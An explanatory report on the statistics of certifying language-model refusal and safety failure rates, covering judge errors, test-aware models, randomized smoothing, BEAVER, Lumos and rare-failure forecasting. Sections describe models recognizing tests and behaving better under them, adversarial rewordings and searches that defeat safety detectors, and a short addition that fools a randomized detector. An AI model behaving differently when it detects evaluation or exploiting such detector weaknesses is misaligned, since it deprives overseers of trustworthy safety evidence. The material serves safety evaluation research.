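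In four of the twelve prompt-injection settings, none of the 20 candidates qualified. The researchers also tried a second method, which rewrites the instructions in response to earlier certification results. Normally this would make the certification data unreliable, because the instructions would gradually be fitted to it. Their program therefore releases only limited, rounded information about each result and stops once it has revealed too much. This method found a certifiable candidate in all twelve settings. Both certificates depend on the mix of attacks, the users and the underlying model staying the same.

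The simple correction can't fix a test whose prompts the developer used for training, because training selects from all the models the computer could represent. A model with a billion internal numbers of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible versions, and ruling out a 1% failure rate for all of them would take more than a trillion prompts. It is much easier to test the model on a few hundred prompts kept out of training.

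### Changing the model after the test

A test result applies to the version tested, and versions can differ greatly. In October 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, received an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate filters for biological content switched off. On one test, the variant refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models, also tested before release with the filters off, had refused 100% (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

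SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100% of requests. The earlier models' record would have been badly misleading about the first variant, whose own result would have been wrong for the second. In variants with the full production safeguards, filters blocked every request throughout. A tester therefore has to name the filters as well as the model version.

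Instead of fully retesting an updated model, a developer can compare its answers with the old version's. If the two versions behave differently on at most a share *d* of prompts, the failure rate can rise by at most *d*. But showing with 95% confidence that *d* is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts with no difference, as many as a new clean test would need. The comparison saves effort only if it is easier to tell whether two answers differ than whether one is harmful.

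### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. This is a worse case of the mismatch between *Q* and *P*, because the model's behavior depends on the difference. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test prompts and refuses them all, but can't distinguish the other 20% from users' prompts. Only those 20% are informative about real use. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/(0.2 × 1,000), or 1.5%, instead of 0.3%. If the model recognizes every test prompt, the test can't provide an upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

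There is evidence that models recognize some tests. In tests of whether it would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Yet when asked, both models could tell these tests from real use, and Opus was slightly better at it, so how often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to whether it can recognize one. This ability removes one reason to assume that models behave the same way in tests and in real use, which is that they can't tell the two apart. It doesn't prove that they behave differently, and a model may still refuse a harmful request in both.

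OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about its own alignment tests, which look for a broader range of misbehavior than refusal tests do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated in September, states that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to consider that result together with OpenAI's findings about the model's awareness of tests.

Kaur points out that if the model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, all its test answers are evidence about that strategy. More prompts of the same kind therefore won't show how it responds to real users. Replaying real users' prompts should make the test harder to detect, provided the tester also reproduces the system prompt, tools and earlier messages.

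Kaur also recommends a positive control: running the whole test on a model known to produce the harm. If the test doesn't detect the harm in that model, finding none in another model is not evidence that the other model is safe. Developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them. The control has a weakness here too, because the model known to be harmful may be worse at recognizing tests than the model the developer wants to release.

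### When the judge misses failures

Suppose the judge notices a share *s* of failures and misses the rest. The chance that a prompt produces a recorded failure is then *s* × *p* instead of *p*, and the chance of a test with no recorded failures is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/(*sn*)

For 1,000 prompts with no recorded failures, the bound is 0.3% if the judge detects every failure, 0.6% if it detects half and 3% if it detects one in ten. The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to detect every failure. If it always misses one kind of harmful answer, *s* is zero for that kind, and the test puts no bound on how often the model gives such answers.

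The tester has to measure *s* on answers that people have already labeled harmful. Suppose the judge flags 45 of 50 such answers. The estimate of *s* is 90%, but the tester can be 95% confident only that *s* is above about 80%. Using that lower figure, the cautious bound for 1,000 prompts is 0.37%. The limit on *s* and the limit from the 1,000 prompts each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the tester can claim only 90% confidence in the result.

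A clean test provides no harmful answers for measuring *s*, so the 50 answers have to come from another model or an earlier version, whose harmful answers may be easier to spot. A crude model might comply openly, while a newer one might begin with a warning and then help anyway. A judge that catches nearly all the open compliance could still miss most of the harmful answers that begin with a warning.

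### When the judge raises false alarms

Suppose the judge wrongly flags some acceptable answers. These false alarms can't make the upper bound too low, because they only make a clean result less likely, but they do make very low failure rates impossible to show. If the judge flags one in 1,000 acceptable answers, a model that never fails would still get about ten flags in 10,000 prompts. Its upper bound would be 0.17%, and a larger test would bring that closer to 0.1% but never below it.

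If the tester knew *f* and *s* exactly, subtraction would solve this. The share of flagged answers is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so

*p* = (share flagged − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

An error in *f* produces an almost equal error in the estimated failure rate. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 this way, the tester would have to know *f* to within much less than one in 100,000, which would take another huge test.

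The other solution is for people to read all the flagged answers. This removes false alarms to the extent that the readers are reliable, but it doesn't recover failures that the judge missed. Ladkin and Littlewood list perfect detection, with no missed failures and no false alarms, among the conditions for applying the standard formulas to software, and refusal tests don't come close to meeting it.

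### What people found in 312 apparent failures

Moshood and colleagues compared statements in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the models' behavior. They took 178 candidate statements from sections on self-harm, violence and bias, and three researchers agreed that 56 of them were claims about safety. Only 29 of those could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or a test that outsiders couldn't repeat.

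SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests, had at least one relevant prompt for 17 of the 29 testable claims. It had none for the other 12, even though it covers the same broad subjects. A benchmark can therefore have a self-harm category without testing what a developer claims about self-harm.

Complying with a harmful request also doesn't contradict every claim. One system card stated that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, and a harmful answer would confirm that. The researchers found 11 claims that a harmful answer would contradict, and the benchmark covered nine of them.

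Each model refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts chosen from the benchmark. The researchers then sent both models the 1,836 altered prompts and had three automatic judges vote on each answer. After leaving out altered versions of prompts that a model hadn't originally refused, they had 3,417 answers. The judges flagged 312 of these (9.1%) as failures. Three people then reviewed every flagged case.

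| What the reviewers decided | Cases |
|---|---|
| The alteration had changed the intent of the request | 159 |
| No agreement on whether the intent had changed | 18 |
| The model had not really complied | 94 |
| Unclear, or no agreement, whether it had complied | 22 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |
| Total | 312 |

Only 6.1% of the apparent failures were real, which lowers the failure rate from 9.1% of answers to 0.56%. In 159 cases, most of the false alarms, the altered prompt no longer asked for the same harmful thing, so an answer to it may have been acceptable. In at least 94 cases, the judges had misread the answer.

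In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the prompts behind the flagged answers. A model that refuses most harmful requests will mainly answer the ones that have become harmless, so these are overrepresented among its apparent failures. The better a model is at refusing harmful requests, the larger the share of false alarms is likely to be. Even if most altered prompts in a random sample are still harmful, testers can't assume the same of the prompts that led to flagged answers.

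The 19 failures still matter because a few confirmed cases are enough to refute a claim that a model always refuses something. They came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original prompt that the researchers could test, and they contradicted six of the nine claims.

The reviewers' checks aren't enough to establish the failure rate, even for these altered prompts. The reviewers didn't look at the 3,105 answers that the judges had passed, so the number of failures among them is unknown. Even if they had read 300 of those at random and found no failures, the upper bound on the share of missed failures would have been 1%, or about 31 answers, which is more than the 19 failures they confirmed. The reviewers also agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.557 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If all 22 doubtful cases were failures,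 the total among the flagged answers would be 41, not counting any cases where the reviewers disagreed about intent.

### Judges that react to wording

A language model used as a judge can be as sensitive to wording as the models it scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models, which screen other models' answers for safety. One gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 out of 1. It gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", a score of 0.41, low enough to label it unsafe.

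Pinneri and Louizos then had a language model paraphrase a large set of answers and checked whether any paraphrase changed a guard model's label. Depending on the guard model, the label changed for 0.06% to 0.8% of the answers it had confidently labeled safe and for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labeled unsafe.

The second range is alarming for refusal tests, because when the judge labels a harmful answer safe, the test misses a failure. The exact percentages may be off, though. The groups of unsafe answers may have been small, since a rate of exactly 75% is possible with as few as four answers. The same small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept their meaning, so some paraphrases may have been safer than the original answers. An answer also counted if even one of its paraphrases changed the label, so the rate for a typical paraphrase would be lower.

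Training can make guard models more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos trained each one to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar score, and label changes fell by about 58% on average. But when they used the plain average of the scores as the target, accuracy fell, and label changes became rare partly because the guard models drifted toward calling everything safe. A test scored by such a judge would show few failures even if the tested model often gave harmful answers. A different target, which leaned toward the less safe scores in doubtful cases, improved consistency and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average.

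Because judges are sensitive to wording, they also make more mistakes on some models than on others. Each model tends to phrase its answers in its own style. If a judge scores that style as safe, it may miss most of that model's failures, even if it caught 90% of another model's.

### The test itself can be wrong

Mistakes can also come from other parts of the test setup. Shen found that the correct answer was the first option in all 817 questions of the TruthfulQA version used for the experiment, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program would have scored 24.8%. In a refusal test, a connection error that returned empty answers could similarly inflate the score if the judge counted empty answers as refusals.

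Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 2011 that when tests are easy to run in large numbers, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the scoring. This shift is much greater with language models. Showing a failure rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million prompts with no failures, which a tester could run in days. A judge with one false alarm per 10,000 answers would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them, and a team of people could read those in a few weeks. Nobody would read the other 29,997,000, so the claim would depend on how many failures the judge had missed.

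## Can any guarantee cover the worst phrasing?

If the judge never makes a mistake and the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, a test with no failures gives a sound upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't show that every phrasing is safe. A worst-case claim requires either testing every prompt in the set or knowing something about how the model behaves on untested prompts. Several methods provide such knowledge for small, explicit sets of inputs, but none covers all the ways of wording a request.

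### Why test results alone are not enough

For any model that passes a test, and any prompt *z* that the test left out, there could be a second model that behaves identically on every other prompt but always answers *z* harmfully. Both models are equally likely to produce any given test result, however many answers the tester samples. A tester who grants worst-case certificates based only on test results would therefore grant them to both models equally often, and any certificate granted to the second model would be false.

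Choosing the prompts at random doesn't solve this. If the tester picks *n* of *M* possible prompts, at least one prompt has at most an *n*/*M* chance of being in the test, and the second model could fail on that one.

A programmer could build the second model by adding a few lines of code that look for *z*. The claim that training would never produce such a model rests on a belief about training, not on the test.

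### Finding one bad phrasing

A request like the dinner example, with ten words and five options for each, has 9,765,625 phrasings. If exactly one is bad, a tester who draws *n* phrasings without repeats finds it with probability *n*/9,765,625. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the tester has to try 95% of the phrasings, or about 9.3 million. With independent draws, which can repeat, the tester needs about 29 million. If the request is two such sentences long, the same chance takes about 91 trillion draws, even without repeats.

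These figures assume that the model always fails on the bad phrasing. If it fails only half the time, a tester who tries every phrasing once still has a 50% chance of missing the problem.

Random testing is much more likely to find a bad phrasing when there are more of them. If there are ten, trying 26% of all phrasings gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if there are 100, trying 3% is enough.

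### Someone who searches

A test of 1,000 phrasings, drawn with equal probability, that finds no failures puts the failure rate below 0.3%. That still allows about 29,000 bad phrasings among the 9.8 million. The bound limits how often users come across one if they choose their words without regard to the safeguards. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a harmful answer, because they favor wordings that seem to work. If the failure rate were 0.3%, even random guessing would have a 50% chance of success within about 230 tries.

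A search can find failures much faster than blind guessing. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, one ordinary rewrite of a request raised the probability of failure from about one in eight million to 28%.

The tester can search for bad phrasings too, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search on 50 AdvBench requests with full access to three small open models and their defenses. After the search, at most 2% of responses still contained a refusal phrase when the defense always treated the same input the same way, compared with 62 to 88% when the defense altered its input at random. Chen and colleagues don't take the higher figures as evidence of safety, because the randomness also makes searching harder. They give an example of a short addition that leads one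 randomized detector to label a harmful request safe.

### What could bridge the gap

A tester could assume that the model behaves smoothly, meaning that similar prompts have similar failure probabilities. Suppose that changing one word could raise *q*(*x*) by at most 0.1 percentage points. If *q*(*x*) were zero for one tested phrasing, it would be at most 0.3% for each of the 8,440 other phrasings that differ from that one by three words or fewer. The tester would need at least 1,157 well-placed phrasings to put all 9.8 million within three words of a tested one, so the assumption could greatly reduce the number of tests needed from 9.3 million.

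This assumption has little support when the inputs are free text. A single word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a model that handles both correctly must respond very differently to nearly identical text, as conventional software can. Ordinary rewrites that keep the intent can also change a model's behavior a great deal, as the jump to 28% shows. Checking the assumption runs into the original problem that testers can try only some of the possible phrasings. Pinneri and Louizos call a guard model perfectly robust if it gives an answer and all its paraphrases the same label, but they could check only paraphrases generated by a language model.

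A mathematical proof about the model would avoid sampling altogether. For small neural networks, researchers can take a whole range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If that range contains no wrong answer, no input in the starting range can produce one. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't work for today's language models. The calculation doesn't scale to their size, the ranges become too wide to be informative, and outsiders can't see the internal numbers of commercial models. Each new model design would also need its own verifier. Even a practical method would need a formal definition of a harmful answer, and there isn't one.

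A developer could instead restrict the inputs. Suppose that a chatbot accepts only 1,000 fixed prompts, and that the tester samples 2,995 answers to each and finds no failures. If any prompt had a failure probability *q*(*x*) of 0.1% or more, the chance of finding no failures would be at most 5%. About three million answers would therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that *q*(*x*) is below 0.1% for every prompt on the list. The guarantee would still hold if a program matched each user's message to the nearest prompt on the list, because the model would never receive the user's own words. But the chatbot could then answer only 1,000 questions, and passing along any of the user's text would break the guarantee.

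### What certification methods guarantee

Researchers use "certification" for methods that guarantee different things. Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector with randomized smoothing. Lumos, a system built by Chaudhary and colleagues, certifies a model's average behavior over a stated prompt distribution. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower limits on how often a model fails on a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates only a lower limit, but can do so for much rarer failures.

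| Method | What stays fixed | What the tester samples | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | One prompt and a safety detector | Random edits to the prompt | Every prompt within a few word substitutions |
| Lumos | A model, a judge and a program that generates prompts | Prompts | The average over the generated prompts |
| BEAVER | One prompt, a model and a judge | Nothing | That prompt |
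| Nazeri and colleagues' search | One prompt, a model and a judge | Nothing that affects the guarantee | That prompt, with a lower limit only |

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing became established in image recognition, where the random edit is a slight change to every pixel. Chen and colleagues apply it to a detector, which is a language model with instructions to label requests safe or unsafe. For one harmful prompt, the simplest version works like this:

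1. Replace each token (a word or part of a word) with a blank, independently, with a probability of 10%.
2. Have another model fill in the blanks.
3. Record whether the detector labels the repaired text unsafe.
4. Repeat this many times with new random blanks, counting each label as a vote.
5. Flag the prompt if the share of "unsafe" votes reaches a threshold.

The guarantee comes from comparing the prompt with an altered version. Let β be the chance of blanking a token, and suppose that someone swaps *d* tokens for others. With probability βᵈ, the blanks fall on all *d* swapped positions. The swaps then leave no trace, so both prompts give the same blanked texts and the same votes. The other texts make up a share of 1 − βᵈ. In the worst case, the detector votes "unsafe" on all of these for the original prompt and on none of them for the altered one. So

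share of votes after the swaps ≥ share of votes before − (1 − βᵈ)

Suppose β is 10% and 99.95% of the votes on the original prompt are "unsafe". That share must be at least 9.95% after one swap, 0.95% after two and 0.05% after three. After four swaps the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

No one can improve this bound using the vote share alone. Chen and colleagues show that, for any vote share, a detector could have exactly that share on the original prompt and drop to the bound on the altered one. The argument about two models that agree on every tested prompt has the same form. A better bound requires either an extra assumption about the detector, such as smoothness, or measurements at several prompts.

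A majority vote doesn't work here, because even a unanimous "unsafe" vote on the original prompt guarantees only 10% "unsafe" votes after one swap. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a prompt if just 0.0046% of the votes are "unsafe". They chose this threshold by testing 100,000 random edits of each of a set of harmless prompts. If none of a prompt's edits draws an "unsafe" vote, the 99% upper confidence bound on its share of "unsafe" votes is 0.0046%. With a threshold of 10% or 50%, the guarantee covered zero swaps on average.

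The threshold is so low that a service would have to check about 65,000 randomly edited copies of a message exactly at the threshold to have a 95% chance of catching it. The rate of false alarms at this threshold is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues had no separate set of harmless prompts to measure it on.

### What two weeks of computing bought

For each setup, Chen and colleagues certified 50 AdvBench prompts with a million random edits each. They used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a 99% lower confidence bound on each prompt's vote share, then put that bound into the formula. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately, so the chance that at least one of 50 guarantees is wrong could be as high as 39%. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors, but much of that computing was unnecessary, because 100,000 edits per prompt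 would have given the same average guarantee as a million.

The guarantee covered an average of 2.00 swapped tokens when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the detector. A version that replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks covered 2.02. With the smaller Vicuna-7B, both versions covered about one.

A guarantee that covers two token swaps is narrow, but a correct detector could hardly do better on these prompts. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, swapping those two tokens can make it harmless, so the detector should stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues marked the tokens that each prompt's harmful meaning depended on, and estimated that a guarantee consistent with that meaning could cover 2.12 swaps on average.

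Even this narrow set is far too large to test in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has roughly 167 billion versions within two swaps. The guarantee covers all of them, so if it is correct, no search within the set can succeed. This coverage is the best argument for the method, and no random sample of prompts can provide it.

But most of those 167 billion versions are nonsense, and ordinary rewordings fall outside the set. "What's a quick meal for hungry kids?" has the same intent as the earlier, longer dinner request but shares few words with it. It also differs in length, and the guarantee doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens. With 10% blanks and this threshold, the guarantee can't cover more than four swaps, even for a perfect detector, because 0.1⁵ is below 0.0046%. Using more blanks raises that ceiling but hides more of the request. For Llama-3-8B,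 raising the share of blanks from 10% to 50% cut the average guarantee from 1.82 swaps to 0.94.

The guarantee also applies to the detector, not the chatbot behind it. In principle, the same formula could certify a chatbot's answers, but Chen and colleagues consider the bound too weak for that to be practical.

Other versions of the method also depend on which changes they permit. *CluCERT* (2025) argues that masking disrupts grammar and meaning, so the resulting certificates are ineffective against changes that preserve meaning. CluCERT's own guarantee counts changes to a filtered version of the text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) assumes the tokens that give a prompt its structure can't change, and covers a limited number of substitutions among the others.

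*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM, a defense that relies on a stronger assumption. SmoothLLM sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the chatbot and takes a majority vote on the answers. Its guarantee covers harmful requests with an added string of text that defeats the safeguards, and it assumes that the string stops working once a certain number of its characters change. If a random alteration breaks the string 70% of the time, a majority of eleven copies will be safe 92% of the time. The assumption may be reasonable for strings that look like gibberish, but a natural rewording of a request has no added string to break, and a model can usually still understand it with a few typos.

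### Certifying a stated prompt distribution

Lumos, a programming language for specifying prompt distributions, covers the average case rather than the worst. In one example, the program links related harmful questions in a network and builds a conversation by following the links at random. Lumos then draws independent conversations, sends them to the model, has a judge score the answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. The resulting claim is an ordinary statistical one, but other people can read, criticize and rerun the program that defines the distribution.

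Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test models that answer questions about pictures. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B 200 simulated road scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers was 78 to 88% in clear weather and 3 to 10% in heavy rain. The researchers call this a critical safety failure, although wrongly declining to turn is less dangerous than wrongly going ahead. The test is better evidence of how much the choice of distribution matters, since a certificate for clear weather would have badly misrepresented performance in rain.

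They defend average-case claims by arguing that isolated failures are inevitable when the set of possible inputs is so large. They conclude that statistical certification offers "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments." That is roughly right for free text if the tester can't look inside the model, although randomized smoothing can give a worst-case guarantee for a small set of inputs without looking inside. Accepting some failures also leaves the model exposed to people who look for them.

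### Checking all the answers to one prompt

BEAVER removes the other source of chance, the sampling of answers. It treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree where each branch adds one token. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved answer. If that answer is unfinished, BEAVER uses the model to calculate the probability of every next token. If it is complete, the judge labels it.

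At any point, the total probability of all answers is split between acceptable, failing and undecided answers. If 70% is acceptable and 12% is failing, *q*(*x*) must lie between 12% and 30%. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this range is certain to be correct if the judge is right. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, so it works for open models and for developers testing their own models, but not for outsiders testing a commercial chatbot.

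Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three kinds of failure. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards. They called a prompt risky if more than 10% of the possible answers were failures, and safe otherwise. Of the 300 prompts for toxic language, 279 were risky for Llama-3.3-70B, one was safe, and 20 were undecided. For Qwen3-4B, 54 were risky, 142 were safe, and 104 were undecided.

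Each prompt took about two minutes, even though the toxicity test limited answers to 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, an average of 22% of the probability was still undecided at the end. BEAVER can therefore identify prompts that fail often, but it is far from showing that a typical prompt fails less than once in 1,000 answers. Longer answers make this harder because the number of branches grows very quickly with length.

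Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. Their sampling method added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew, which is a slow way to find a risky prompt. The same amount of computing would produce about 78 full answers. If half of them were toxic, an ordinary confidence interval would put the failure probability far above 10%. BEAVER's advantage is that its limits on that probability are certain.

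BEAVER can also support a claim about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set of combinations, so they could apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of risky ones. In the test for leaked email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations were risky for each of the five models. This is a lower limit because undecided prompts count as not risky. For an upper limit, a tester would have to count all undecided prompts as risky. In Qwen3-4B's toxicity results, that would raise the number of risky prompts from 54 to 158.

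They argue that such a certificate is useful because it describes the model itself, without filters that a user could remove. Anyone who downloads an open model could also repeat the calculation on the prompts they expect to receive. Chaudhary and colleagues have already combined the two systems, using Lumos to generate the prompts and BEAVER to check the answers.

### Proving that a failure is possible

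Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful answers instead of the most probable ones. They compare the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to choose promising branches. The probabilities of the harmful answers they find add up to a lower limit on *q*(*x*). If the search goes badly, the limit will be low, but it will still be correct.

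They tried this on four prompts with small open models, at several temperatures. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit was always zero. The search found some in nearly every setting, which gave lower limits from about 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

A lower limit of one in a million on the chance of a harmful answer can matter for a service that receives the request millions of times. A limit of 10⁻³⁴ is too small to matter in practice, because at that probability the answer would take about 3 × 10²⁰ years to appear at a million attempts per second. We already knew that a model sampling without restrictions has some chance of giving any answer, and the search adds a minimum value for that chance.

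This method can't show that failures are rare. In the setting with the highest lower limit, sampling gave an upper confidence bound of 10%, so the true probability could be anywhere from 1.3 in a million to one in ten. Wadhwa and colleagues also object that the method can show a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. When they ran their own version with the same budget per prompt as BEAVER, it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did and could not certify any prompts as safe.

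Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method from single prompts to prompt distributions. They also point out that the search produces actual harmful answers, which developers can use to train the model not to give them, though the old limit wouldn't apply to the retrained model.

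## Can very rare failures be estimated before they are seen?

An ordinary refusal test records a pass or a fail for each prompt. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries will nearly always pass, and so will one that draws a harmful answer once in a trillion. On a busy service, the first could cause failures every day, while the second would probably never cause one. A tester who knew each prompt's failure probability *q*(*x*) could tell the two apart without seeing either fail.

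Researchers have used such probabilities in two ways. In extrapolation, they use the failure probabilities of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among many more prompts. In importance sampling, they measure small probabilities with less computation by sampling from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference.

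### Extending a line

The extrapolation method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic. They found that as a tester examines more prompts, the highest failure probability found so far tends to rise in a regular way. The method works like this:

1. Calculate *q*(*x*) for each of *m* test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *q*(*x*)).
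3. Take the ten highest scores. For the *i*-th highest, estimate the share *S* of all prompts that score above it as *i*/(*m* + 1).
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. To forecast the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

(The original paper prints the last formula with ln *n* − *b*, which is a sign error.) The method uses a double logarithm because a probability can't exceed 1, and a line through the probabilities themselves would eventually do so. The score can be any number, and every point on the extended line converts back to a valid probability.

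Suppose a tester calculates the failure probabilities of 999 phrasings, and on the fitted line the tenth-highest is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Then *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, the formula gives a score of −1.41, which corresponds to a failure probability of 1.7%. For a second model, the tenth-highest on the line is one in two million and the highest is one in a million.

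| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest failure probability, first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | 1 in 517,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 276,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 152,000 |

With one answer per prompt, either model would almost certainly answer all 999 phrasings without a failure, and the rule of three would give both an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But at 100,000 prompts the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 4,600.

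The same line gives the share of prompts whose failure probability is above any chosen level. For the first model, about one prompt in 2.6 million should fail more than 10% of the time. A tester can combine the line with the measured probabilities to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* requests. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt fails often, because many small probabilities add up.

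### Why the line might be straight

The argument comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of draws above ψ is

*S* = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

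where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, this is almost equal to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), so ln *S* is about −ψ/β + μ/β. That is a straight line with *a* = −1/β and *b* = μ/β. The scores don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution themselves, as long as their maximum tends towards one.

Theory doesn't guarantee that the maximum belongs to this family rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy. When developers train language models with more computation, the logarithm of the average prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of computation. Taking the worst of more prompts is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but trusting it requires checking its forecasts.

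### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They tested two models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base versions. Sampling enough answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to answer with one fixed harmful sentence. From the results on 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

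For comparison, they tried a log-normal fit, which describes all the scores with a single bell curve instead of using only the top ten. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an average log error of 1 means forecasts are typically off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Average log error, line through the top ten | Average log error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| The highest failure probability | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
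| The share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 4,500) |
| The chance of at least one failure | 1.3 (a factor of 19) | 2.5 (a factor of 330) |

The line's forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

The paper's headline result is better than the table suggests. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But 100,000 queries can be split this way only once, so the 86% comes from at most 76 combinations of subject and model. The remaining 14% of forecasts also seem to have been far off. With 1,000 queries instead of 900, the average log error was 1.2. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the rest must have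 been off by a factor of around 300 or more on average.

A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm, since a model can give the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three for reusing the highest probability in the test. This experiment is closer to what a refusal test should measure, but it took about a million answers per subject. It left out subjects on which any of the first 100 queries failed at least half the time, because a developer wouldn't need a forecast for those.

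All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. They also gave no margins of error and never forecast failures for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they tested.

### When the line bends

The method did worse in a later test, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The test used chatbot prompts that had been marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test measured offensive first words rather than failures to refuse, but its prompts came from real users, whereas those in the original study came from a language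 model.

They trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance, because only ten points determine the line. The usual rule for placing those points makes the forecast too high on average, which probably helps explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low. The second is curvature. If the true curve bends upward beyond the tested range, the straight line falls below it. The third is a rare kind of prompt that the test happened to miss.

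No choice of curve can fix the third problem. Suppose that one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a kind that the first invented model answers harmfully half the time. A test of 999 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts would stay at 1.7%, even though those prompts would include about five of this kind. The forecast can therefore fail badly even when its main assumption holds, which is that prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution.

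Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that imitated real use, then trained the model so that the forecast from the small set matched the result on the large one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. Training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, so they recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

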